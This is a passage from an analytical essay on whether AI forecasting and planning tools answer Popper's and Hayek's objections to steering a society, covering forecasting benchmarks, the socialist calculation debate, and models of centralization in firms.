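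How much foresight steering requires depends on its aim. A coalition that wants to keep several options open can manage with quick reactions and rough odds. But one that wants civilization to reach a particular condition in three hundred years must either know which discoveries will be made by then or prevent them. Popper's argument assumes that knowledge is growing, so a ruler can make the future far more predictable by stopping research. This is a temptation for a planner with a fixed goal, and it gives everyone else a reason to be wary of such goals.

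### How far ahead AI systems can see

AI could weaken Popper's objection if it forecast much better than people do. The best public evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute that compares models with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate on many earlier questions. According to Epoch AI, the models assign probabilities to events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so they cannot have learned the answers in training. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their probability, and "dataset" questions are generated automatically from series such as share prices or counts of armed conflict.

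In 2025 the superforecasters were clearly ahead of the best language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

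By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as unfavourable to it about 41 per cent of the time. The figure was 14 to 16 per cent for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions. In April the superforecasters had still led on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8 (higher is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

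Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its complaint in *Not So Fast* is fair. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable every month. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged this and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated from existing trends that the best humans should in theory stay ahead for about another six months. But part of that calculation was already about nine months old, several people in the field thought it understated AI progress, and a few top superforecasters were no longer confident that they could beat AI systems.

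A less obvious problem is that forecasters can see the current market price when they answer the market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared their accuracy with that of the price. By 11 August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved questions did worse than the price. None did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price, so their parity on these questions may partly reflect that both can tell when the price is good and stay close to it.

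The forecasting horizon matters more than any of this to anyone hoping to steer a civilization. A system can appear on the preliminary leaderboard about ten days after submission and on the main one after fifty days. The Cassi entry that Dominus examined is dated 10 May 2026, so by mid-August nobody could have scored it on any question more than about three months out. The results that established parity do not reach even one year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats it as an open question whether such accuracy would carry over to vaguer questions with long horizons. Waiting decades for the answers is not much use, but one could train a model only on texts from before 1930 and ask it about 1950, which would at least test it against discoveries it had never read about.

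### More discoveries, sooner

AI also speeds up the growth of knowledge, which Popper said made history unpredictable. The clearest case is mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) reported that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months, an event with "no precedent in the history of science". Only a few years earlier, people had mocked the leading models because they could not reliably multiply numbers.

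One of them was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved it in November 2026 with the company's internal models. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". Yudkowsky also said that people had for decades named solving this problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. They had foreseen the event and had a view about its meaning, but were wrong about the date by about nine years. Pure mathematics seldom changes a society quickly, so these results are better evidence about the pace of discovery than about the course of history.

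Forecasts of AI bear more directly on history, and specialists have struggled with them. The AI Futures Project is a small group that publishes regular estimates of when AI will reach various levels of ability. On 16 August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Then METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Their most aggressive model, less than three months old, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent.

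They revised their dates sharply. Their main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August the most bullish of them gave it even odds of arriving before 2029, but in November all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development.

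A single surprise of this size does not prove much. Anyone who assigns a 4 per cent probability to many events should expect some of them to happen, and METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were only 1.3. The Forecasting Research Institute did better with a similar method. In 2025 it drew a straight line through the models' scores and projected parity with superforecasters for late 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Parity came within that interval, or very nearly did. But the interval spans two years for an event about a year away, and the projection covered only the systems' accuracy, not how they would work or what people would do with them.

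Better forecasting extends how far ahead people can predict, but faster discovery shortens it. Suppose a forecaster can make useful predictions ten years ahead at the old pace of discovery. If AI triples the pace, the same skill reaches only three years and four months ahead, because that period now contains as many discoveries as ten years did. To keep the ten-year range, AI forecasters would have to predict across three times as many discoveries. So far they have matched the best humans only on questions a few months out, and within a few months AI has also helped to solve dozens of open problems in mathematics. AI therefore already weakens Popper's objection to steering over months, but it has probably strengthened his objection to steering over decades. People who want to steer that far ahead will have to rely more on noticing surprises early and responding before they grow.

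## Hayek on knowledge that no planner can collect

Hayek thought that an economy runs largely on facts that people on the spot learn first, and that no central authority could gather these facts in time or in a usable form. The manager of a tin mine, for example, may learn on Monday that a shaft has flooded, weeks before the loss shows up in a ministry's figures. This problem arises even when somebody already knows each relevant fact, whereas Popper's argument about prediction concerned knowledge that nobody has yet.

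### From a railway to a planning board

The dispute started with a narrower question about calculation. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) imagined a socialist government deciding whether to build a railway. The railway would make some goods cheaper to transport, but building it would use labour, iron, coal and machines that could have gone elsewhere. To compare the saving with the cost, the government would have to express both in a single unit. A private company would use money prices, which Mises thought a socialist government would lack for iron and machines. The government could still order the railway, but only on the basis of "vague estimates".

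Mises thought socialists could still make some decisions. People could trade their rations of beer and cigars, so consumer goods could have prices, and a government could tell whether it preferred more wine to more oil. He granted that an unchanging economy could do without calculation, because it could keep repeating whatever had worked before. His objection applied to economies that change, where somebody constantly has to rearrange thousands of half-finished goods.

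The Italian economist Enrico Barone had shown in 1908 that a system of equations could, in principle, describe an efficient socialist economy. In the 1930s Hayek and Lionel Robbins replied that nobody could solve so many equations in practice. Oskar Lange then proposed a way to avoid solving them on paper, which *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) explains in detail. A planning board announces a price for every means of production. Managers of state firms treat these prices as fixed, choose the cheapest combination of inputs, and expand output until making one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. If the steel mills ask for 110 tonnes of coke and the coke works offer 90, the board raises the price of coke. If coke is left over, the board lowers the price. After enough rounds, supply and demand should match for every good.

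Hayek answered Lange in *Socialist Calculation* in 1940. He emphasized that conditions never stop changing, so how close an economy gets to the right prices depends on how fast its prices adjust, and he expected a planning board to adjust them more slowly than buyers and sellers would. Cottrell and Cockshott, who defend central planning, see another weakness in the shortages that occur while the board is still searching for the right price, such as when the mills need 20 tonnes more coke than exists. In a market the coke goes to whoever pays most. Lange did not explain who would go without, or what would happen to the factories waiting for the missing steel.

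### What tin users learn from a price

In 1945 Hayek asked where a planner's numbers would come from. He distinguished two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as chemistry, holds everywhere, and Hayek accepted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best of it. The other kind is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a certain machine stands idle on Thursdays or that a ship is about to sail half empty. Hayek noticed that people tend to look down on shippers and estate agents who make a living from such facts, although finding cargo for a half-empty ship can be as useful as inventing a better engine.

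Almost everybody has some knowledge of this kind, and it is usually useful only if the person who has it can act on it. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". That man doesn't know what is happening elsewhere, but Hayek thought prices would give him most of the information he needed.

Hayek's example was tin. Suppose three firms each use 100 tonnes a year at $20 a kilogram, and a flooded mine takes 100 tonnes off the market. A toymaker would switch to another metal if tin cost more than $22. A cannery would pay up to $30, and an electronics company that needs tin for solder would pay up to $80. The firms bid for the remaining 200 tonnes until the price passes $22 and the toymaker drops out. The tin goes to the two firms willing to pay the most for it, and none of the three needs to know about the mine. A planner who wanted the same result would need to know all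 three firms' limits, and each firm would have a reason to exaggerate its own. The toymaker now buys zinc, which raises the price of zinc for people who don't use tin.

The toymaker learns that tin has become scarcer without learning why. Hayek considered this a great merit because it spares people from following events all over the world. Cockshott and Cottrell (1997), in *Information and Economics*, reply that the cause often matters. The price of tin could be $25 today because the miners are on strike or because the best ore is running out. If it is a strike, the price will soon fall, and a cannery should use up its stocks and wait. If the best ore is running out, the cannery should rebuild its production line to use aluminium.

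They are right about any decision that takes time to pay off. Markets supply some of the missing information, because people also trade tin for delivery months from now. If that tin is much cheaper than today's, traders expect the shortage to pass. But these contracts cover few goods and seldom reach more than a few years ahead, and their prices are informative only because some traders have gone to find out about the strike.

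Hayek added that the price system works less well as prices become more rigid, and tin later became an example. The International Tin Council, set up by governments, bought tin to stop the price from falling below a floor. In the early 1980s the world already had too much tin, but the high price encouraged mining in Brazil and gave can makers another reason to switch to aluminium. The council ran out of money in October 1985, tin trading stopped on the London Metal Exchange, and the price fell by about half.

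### A plan for two industries

Planners usually work out how much each industry should produce by a method that the economist Wassily Leontief developed, called input-output analysis. It starts from a table of how much of each good the industries use up in making one unit of every other good. Here is a table for an invented economy that produces only coal and steel:

| | To make 1 unit of coal | To make 1 unit of steel |
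|---|---|---|
| Coal used | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Steel used | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Households want 10 units of each. If x is the total output of coal and y the total output of steel, the plan has to satisfy two equations:

x = 0.2x + 0.3y + 10

y = 0.4x + 0.1y + 10

The solution is 20 units of each. Making them uses 4 + 6 = 10 units of coal and 8 + 2 = 10 units of steel, which leaves 10 of each for households. The planner can also find this solution without algebra. Making the 10 units of each that households want uses 5 more of each, making those 5 uses another 2.5, and the sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... approaches 20.

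Hayek asks how the planner knows that the coefficient for coal in steelmaking is 0.3, or that households want 10 units of it. Suppose this year's iron ore is poor, so a unit of steel takes 0.4 units of coal, and only the foremen at the steelworks have noticed. The planner orders 20 units of each good. The steelworks burn 8 units of coal instead of 6, and households get 8 instead of 10, even though the planner's arithmetic was correct. Meeting the households' demand would have required about 23.2 units of coal and 21.4 of steel.

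Even a correct total for coal may be misleading, since some of the coal may be the wrong grade or on the wrong side of a mountain pass closed by snow. Hayek argued that statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and that a decision may depend on these differences. The table also assumes only one way to make steel. A real steelworks could use more scrap when coal becomes expensive, and choosing between such methods was the problem Mises had raised with his railway example.

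Simulations can hide this difficulty by giving the planner the numbers. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies with 150 sectors. The planner's average loss, a combined score for unmet demand and other failures, was about 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the better of the two markets. But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favoured the planner, who had the true input-output table, while the market firms made no use of it. In a typical run, 41 per cent of the sectors had no firm. The planner had to estimate demand from imperfect data but was given the input-output coefficients, so the simulation did not test the problem Hayek described for that part of the planner's knowledge.

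### Computing, reporting and discovering

People use the phrase "knowledge problem" for at least three different difficulties, and an answer to one of them may leave the others untouched.

In 1935, Hayek argued that planners face a computing problem because there may be too many equations to solve before the plan is due. Cottrell and Cockshott note that Don Lavoie, a later follower of Hayek, wished Hayek hadn't used this argument because it gave the impression that a faster computer might solve the problem.

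The reporting problem is that relevant knowledge people have does not reach the planner. Sometimes the facts are simple but arrive late, or nobody thought to ask for them. Sometimes the person who has them withholds them, like a Soviet factory manager who hid spare capacity for fear of a higher target. The hardest case is tacit knowledge, know-how that a person can use but cannot fully state. A baker can feel when dough is ready but might struggle to write a rule that would let a stranger do the same.

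Hayek first gave *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* as a lecture in German in 1968. In it he wrote that everyone has a unique combination of skills, most of which they could not "recite in detail or report to a government agency" (Hayek, 2002). He thought much of this knowledge is an ability to spot certain conditions, and that people can use this ability well only when prices show them what others want and how urgently.

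The discovery problem is different because the knowledge does not exist until somebody tries something. Hayek pointed out that it would be absurd to hold a race if everyone knew the winner beforehand. He argued that competition in business is worth its considerable cost only because nobody knows in advance which goods people will want or who can make them most cheaply. Suppose two restaurants open on the same street and one closes within a year. The neighbours preferred the survivor's menu, but a planner could not have learned this by asking them beforehand, because they had never tasted the food.

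Israel Kirzner, an economist who studied under Mises, used the word "alertness" for the successful entrepreneur's tendency to notice opportunities. If apples cost £1 in one town and £2 in the next, and it costs 30p to carry them across, anyone who notices can make 70p an apple without any special skill. Kirzner distinguished this from ordinary searching, where people know what they are looking for. A planner can order officials to search for the price of apples in every town, but it is much harder to order them to notice an opportunity that neither they nor the planner suspects.

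Discovery is probably the deepest of the three problems, but claims about it are hard to test, as Hayek admitted. To measure how well competition discovers things, an observer would have to know everything there was to discover, and then nobody would need the competition. He thought people could check only whether societies that rely on competition do better than others, and he was sure history showed that they do. This evidence compares whole societies that differ in hundreds of ways, and Popper thought people could learn little from such comparisons. East and West Germany are a more helpful comparison than most, since they began with the same language and much the same culture, but they also had different political systems and trading partners. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, points out that market liberals credit competition both with using scattered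 knowledge and with creating new knowledge. Evidence that it does one is not necessarily evidence that it does the other.

### Replies from the computer age

According to Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange*, Lange changed his mind back and forth throughout his life about whether socialism was feasible. In 1967 he said that if he were rewriting his old essay, he would simply put the equations on a computer and have the answer in less than a second. He now saw the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". He conceded that some economies might be too complicated for any computer, and he expected shops to keep selling consumer goods at market prices. He thought computers would be most useful for planning long-term investment, where current prices are a poor guide.

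This answers only the computing problem. The computer can solve the equations in a second, but somebody has to supply them first. Cottrell and Cockshott side with Mises on this point, because no planner could know how much of each good people would buy at prices nobody has ever charged.

Soviet planners had trouble even with the computing. Cottrell and Cockshott report that the first Soviet input-output model, built in 1960, distinguished 157 products in an economy that made about ten million. A 1990 foreword to the essay by Mises repeats the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko's joke that, even with computers, planners would need 30,000 years to finish a complete and balanced plan for a single year.

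In the 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who directed a computing institute in Kyiv, proposed a national network, later known as OGAS. It would have linked a centre in Moscow to about 200 centres in large cities and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. This went beyond Lange's suggestion because it would have helped with reporting as well as computing. But ministries fought over who would control the network, and in 1970 the leadership refused to pay for the full version, so nobody found out how well it would have worked. The network would have carried managers' false figures to Moscow as quickly as true ones, and it offered no particular help with discovery.

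Chile's Project Cybersyn got further with a much smaller system. Salvador Allende's socialist government began it in 1971 with the British management theorist Stafford Beer. Nationalized factories sent production figures by telex to Santiago, where a mainframe program checked them for unusual changes. If it found one, the factory's managers heard first, and the problem went to a higher level only if they failed to fix it in time. When lorry owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out where goods were short and which lorries were still running. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

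Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* presents Cybersyn as close to Lange's computer. Fernández Salguero describes it more accurately as a feedback system, in which people collected data locally and passed only some problems upwards. It did not calculate a plan for the whole economy, and factories dealt with their own problems first, which left much to Hayek's "man on the spot". Cybersyn is some evidence that a government can collect facts of time and place quickly when they come as numbers. It existed too briefly, and in too severe a political crisis, to show much more.

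The most thorough reply came from Cottrell and Cockshott in the 1990s, and they have the stronger argument on computing. Solving the equations for ten million products by the standard exact method takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of that number, and they estimated that a supercomputer of the mid-1980s would have needed about 1.5 million years. They reduced this to three years by using successive approximations, where each round adds a smaller correction, as in the sum 10 + 5 + 2.5, and stopping after twenty rounds. Storing only the inputs each product directly uses, perhaps a hundred on average, reduces the time to about 17 minutes.

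In their later article on the reporting problem, Cockshott and Cottrell argue that Hayek was wrong to think a plan has to fit into one mind, since administrators have always relied on written records, and firms now keep spreadsheets of their inputs and outputs that they could easily send to a planner. Hayek considered the shipper's knowledge of half-empty ships essentially local, but by the 1990s any travel agent could look up empty seats on flights all over the world. When knowledge is too local to send, Cockshott and Cottrell would leave it where it is. The plan would tell a factory what to deliver, and the factory would decide which worker should use which machine, as happens inside large companies.

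Much of this is convincing. Companies now routinely centralize facts that Hayek thought nobody could. However, airline seats are unusually easy to count and describe, and the software of the 1990s could not record what a baker feels in the dough. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig think AI may capture much of this kind of knowledge. The comparison with a large company also has a weakness, which Mises identified in 1920. He said state-owned firms in his day could calculate because everyone else in the economy still traded at prices. A company that plans internally can look up what steel costs outside, but if the whole economy were one company, there would be no outside price.

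To make room for discovery, Cottrell and Cockshott propose an "innovation budget", a share of society's working time set aside for experiments. Two or more agencies would distribute it, so that an inventor rejected by one could try another. A new product would succeed if people were willing to give up at least as many hours of their own labour for it as it took to make. This answers anyone who believes that only private entrepreneurs can innovate, as the US Defense Department paid for the network that grew into the internet.

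A good idea is more likely to be funded when more people can approve it. Suppose the idea looks foolish to nine agencies out of ten, and the agencies judge independently. The inventor has a 19 per cent chance of getting the money with two agencies and an 88 per cent chance with twenty. A socialist state could set up twenty agencies and let them disagree, but it would then be relying on something very like competition to discover good ideas, even though the agencies had no private owners.

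### What prices leave out

Prices clearly don't contain all the information that matters, though Hayek's case against planners is sometimes taken as proof that they do. Mises himself gave the example of a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall. A calculation of its profitability can include the loss of tourists, but not the waterfall's beauty. Mises thought people could simply weigh the beauty directly against the money. That may be true for a single owner who loves waterfalls, but the person who decides often doesn't bear the loss.

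Economists call such a loss an externality. If a steelworks saves $1 a tonne by dumping waste that costs fishermen downstream $3, its steel is cheaper than it should be, and buyers use too much of it. Markets tend to supply too little of a public good. A flood barrier protects everyone behind it whether they have paid or not, so each household may wait for the others to pay, and nobody builds a barrier that all of them want. Prices also mislead buyers when sellers have market power. In 1973 the Arab oil exporters cut production, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Drivers economized, as Hayek would have predicted, but they were responding to a shortage that the exporters had created.

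Even an accurate price reflects what people are able to pay. The electronics company got its tin because it could offer up to $80, while a poor clinic that needed tin just as badly might have dropped out at $21. People who are not yet born can't bid. Investors care about future buyers, but they discount distant benefits, and at 8 per cent a year £100 in thirty years is worth about £10 today. Cottrell and Cockshott cite a proposed tidal barrage across the Severn estuary in Britain, whose critics complained that discounting gave almost no value to the nearly free electricity its turbines would produce after thirty years. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to influence the long-run future, because the people with most at stake affect today's prices only through those who care about them.

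None of this gives a government the knowledge it lacks. To tax the steelworks correctly, it has to find out that the damage is $3 and not $1 or $10, and the fishermen have a reason to exaggerate. But it may need far less knowledge than a central planner would. In 1990 the US Congress limited the total amount of sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit and let them trade permits within the limit. Some stations installed filters, some switched to cleaner coal, and others bought permits. Emissions fell, at a lower cost than most forecasters had expected. Congress needed a rough idea of how much pollution was too much, but it could let the power stations find the cheapest way to cut it. People who want to steer a civilization could do the same wherever what they want to limit can be measured and traded. It is much less clear how they would do it for an aim such as keeping a society open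 to new ideas.

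## Whether AI can do what central planners could not

AI has reopened the argument about central planning because it may be able to collect and use the kind of knowledge that Hayek thought had to stay with the person on the spot. Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, predicted in 2016 that planned economies would grow as data became more plentiful. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), some scholars and policymakers now think AI could overcome the limits on information that once seemed to doom state planning. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the most careful version of this argument, using a mathematical model of when a headquarters should take control away from local managers.

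### Who should own the café

The model has a headquarters and two managers, for example the head office of a café chain and the managers of its two cafés. Each can put in effort that no contract could specify, such as the evenings a manager spends finding out what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Each does this work alone but has to share the proceeds, so everybody tends to do too little. Ownership determines what each could still earn if they stopped working together, and therefore how large a share each can bargain for.

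Headquarters and the two managers divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each the average of what they add on arrival, taken over every order in which the three could arrive. In half of those orders, a given manager arrives before headquarters and has to work alone, because in the model the managers cannot team up without it. In a sixth of them she arrives second, just after headquarters, and in a third she arrives last and completes the group.

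The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together, perhaps because it can move staff between them. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the value of a manager's effort that she could still get without headquarters.

Suppose a week spent learning about local tastes is worth $600 when one manager works with headquarters on one café, and α is 0.1. If she owns the café, arriving second is worth a sixth of $600 to her, or $100. Arriving before headquarters is worth half of the $60 she could make alone, or $30. If headquarters owns both cafés, she has nothing to work with alone and loses the $30, but the $100 becomes λ × $100, because headquarters now brings both cafés. Her reward for arriving last is the same either way. She will therefore work harder under central ownership if λ is above 1.3. For other values of α, the condition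 is

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés. Above this threshold the managers do too, so central ownership is certain to produce more. Below it, central ownership may still produce more if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'.

The result reverses if the manager can't pass on her knowledge, which Hayek thought was usually the case. A headquarters that owns both cafés but has the cooperation of only one manager can run only that manager's café, because running the other requires what its own manager knows. The coordination gain therefore no longer affects the comparison, and the manager's week is worth $100 to her under central ownership and $130 under her own. Headquarters has the same incentives in both cases, so local ownership is better however large λ is.

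Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make much of this knowledge transferable. AI systems can digitize old records, work out experts' rules of thumb from transcripts or eye movements, and find patterns that nobody knew about. For example, a shopkeeper may once have known better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now find that out from sales data. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the café, the first condition applies again.

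### How much headquarters can handle

Even a headquarters that receives every fact may not have time to think about them all. To represent this limit, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N managers and let headquarters process only K of their cafés. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is certain to produce more when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés, α at 0.1 and capacity for 20 of them, λ must exceed about 5.5. Few businesses can make a manager's effort five and a half times as valuable by coordinating it. If AI raises that capacity to 80 cafés, the threshold falls to about 1.4, which seems much easier to reach.

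The fall looks so large partly because the model compares only two arrangements, headquarters owning every café or owning none. A manager has very little reason to work if headquarters owns the café but has no time for it. By the same arithmetic, once λ exceeds about 1.1, a manager has more reason to work if headquarters takes over the café and does have time for it. A chain with λ at 2 and capacity for 20 cafés would probably do best to own 20 and leave the rest to their managers, as many franchises do. If that is right, better AI would centralize a business a few cafés at a time rather than all at once at a threshold.

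### From a chain of cafés to a country

All of this concerns firms. A café chain buys flour and sells coffee at prices set by other people's trading, so its headquarters never has to work out what flour is worth to the rest of the economy. Avi Goldfarb, an economist who studies AI, discussed the model at length, and in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* he doubts that it supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

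In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, Davidson (2024) argues that a firm cannot grow into a planned economy. He relies on the economist Murray Rothbard, who concluded from Mises's point about outside prices that one firm could never own everything. Davidson also describes how General Motors centralized its decisions in the early 1920s, then discovered in the downturn of 1924 that it had no reliable figures on how many of its cars people were buying. Its president, Alfred Sloan, hurriedly set up regular reports from dealers and paid an outside firm for data on new registrations.

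Rothbard's limit probably takes effect gradually. Companies often use parts that nobody else buys or sells, and they estimate what these are worth from the cost of the materials and labour. Such estimates get worse as fewer market prices are available, which is roughly what Rothbard expected, but he did not show how bad they would be for a planner with very good AI. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed planning to be impossible in principle. The café model doesn't show that planning is possible, but it gives a reason to expect larger companies, and a company can grow a great deal before it runs out of outside prices.

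### Are decisions already moving to the centre?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their early evidence mainly from American shops. In the 1980s, the chain Mrs. Fields Cookies ran its stores with a program designed at headquarters. The program forecast how many customers would come and gave each store instructions on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 it had a system that wrote each store's orders automatically, and central managers decided what every store would stock.

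Over the same period, the share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Companies in other industries that invested heavily in information technology also grew, with sales increasing much more than staff.

Mrs. Fields and Walmart show that headquarters will take decisions away from store managers when technology makes it practical. They are weaker evidence about AI, because almost all of this happened before language models existed. Large chains also grew for other reasons, such as cheap imports and mergers. An industry can also be concentrated without being centralized, since a large chain could let each store manager choose the stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. Their one example with a modern AI in charge is Project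 Vend, in which Anthropic let a language model make the main decisions for a small shop. The model made some absurd choices, and the shop did not make a profit.

AI could also move decisions away from the centre. Goldfarb points out that in a franchise the local routines are often written in the manual, while head office staff have the skills that are hard to explain, such as marketing and managing suppliers. If AI makes those skills available to everybody, the owner of one restaurant can forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. In one experiment that Goldfarb cites, individuals with AI did as well as teams without it at developing new ideas. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, so these skills may soon spread beyond head office.

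Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that knowledge can move in both directions, but they expect the centre to prevail wherever coordination matters a lot. This is partly because a headquarters needs only one link to each café, while by their count 100 cafés dealing directly with one another would need 9,900. So many links are a serious obstacle when people have to negotiate every agreement, but much less of one if AI agents can do it for a few cents each. Goldfarb also mentions Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, which give millions of independent sellers shared payments and logistics while leaving each seller to choose what to sell. The café model leaves out direct deals between managers, so it cannot show whether AI would help headquarters more than it would help managers do without a headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig seem to have become a little more cautious. They wrote in the September 2025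 draft of their abstract that powerful AI "shifts" the best place for control, but the version on the book's official page has "can shift".

### What critics think AI cannot know

Other critics accept that AI will help companies plan but think Hayek's central point still holds. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, argues that data are not the same as knowledge and that predicting is not the same as discovering. Davidson illustrates a similar view with an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. If someone unexpectedly asked what you would pay for a can of grapefruit sparkling water, you might have no idea. You find out when you are at an airport, choosing between a $1.99 can and filling your bottle for free, or when you have just walked five miles in the heat. On this view, a planner can't collect the preference beforehand because it doesn't exist yet.

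This is not enough to support Davidson's conclusion. Shops have records of millions of such choices and can use them to forecast fairly well how many cans they will sell on a hot day, even if no customer could have told them. They would have much more trouble forecasting sales of a drink that nobody had tasted.

Davidson also says that AI is "backward looking" because it learns from past data, and he doubts that it could notice anything truly new. He cites a 2023 finding that language models do not generalize beyond their training data. In 2026, however, AI helped solve dozens of open mathematical problems whose solutions were not in anybody's data, so learning from the past evidently does not prevent a system from producing something new. But a company can find out whether people want a new drink only by offering it to them, whereas a mathematician can check a proof without any such trial.

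Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* has the most detailed account of what AI supposedly lacks. It describes a bank manager meeting a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture and the rhythm of his speech, but she could not list the cues. The essay offers several reasons why a model could not replace her:

- She interprets what she sees through years of experience in the town, which more processing power would not supply.
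- Her own reputation is at stake, and she can change the conversation by asking another question.
- Any training data would leave things out, because somebody had to decide to record the transcript and not the handshake.

Cosmos Institute admits that driving once seemed just as hard to put into words and that cars now drive themselves, but argues that driving mostly involves seeing and moving, whereas AI "falters in complicated social reasoning games". A reader responded on its site that predictions about where AI will falter have not held up well over the past decade.

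Cosmos Institute's remark that "nothing in the current trajectory suggests we are close" to machines that could do the planner's job now looks far too confident, given recent results on the Remote Labor Index. This benchmark gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025) introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) reported 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was a newer model and also had better supporting software. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for its successor.

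These scores do not show that AI could replace the bank manager, because someone has already decided what each freelance project is for and written instructions, while part of her skill is noticing problems that nobody mentioned. Agents also do worse when the standard is closer to ordinary employment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. But an argument against planning that depends on AI's current limits may not hold for long. The point about the missing handshake is also weaker than it looks, because the bank could put a camera in the room, though customers might not accept being filmed.

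Cosmos Institute is more convincing about products that do not exist yet. In 1979 Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. He had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach. An AI with enough videos of beaches might have detected the same habit and suggested a portable player, so the idea doesn't seem to require a human. But people came to want a Walkman partly because Walkmans existed, and nobody could have been sure they would want one without selling some.

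### A simulated planner that wins every time

The June 2026 benchmark by Fernández Salguero might seem to show that planners now have the advantage over markets. It scores each system by a loss that combines eleven kinds of failure, including inequality, corruption and pollution. The planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.27 for the better of the two markets and 0.31 for the ordinary market, which had less smooth prices and smaller reserves. The planner won in all fifteen simulated economies and in another hundred that Fernández Salguero generated as a check. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8 per cent of the demand for essential goods unmet, and the ordinary market left 78 per cent.

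Fernández Salguero denies that this shows planning to be superior. The planner was given the true input-output table, but that is far from the only reason. Many sectors had no firm because the program assigned 140 firms at random to 150 sectors, which leaves about 59 empty on average. Firms could not move into an empty sector, however profitable, whereas in a real market a shortage tends to attract new producers.

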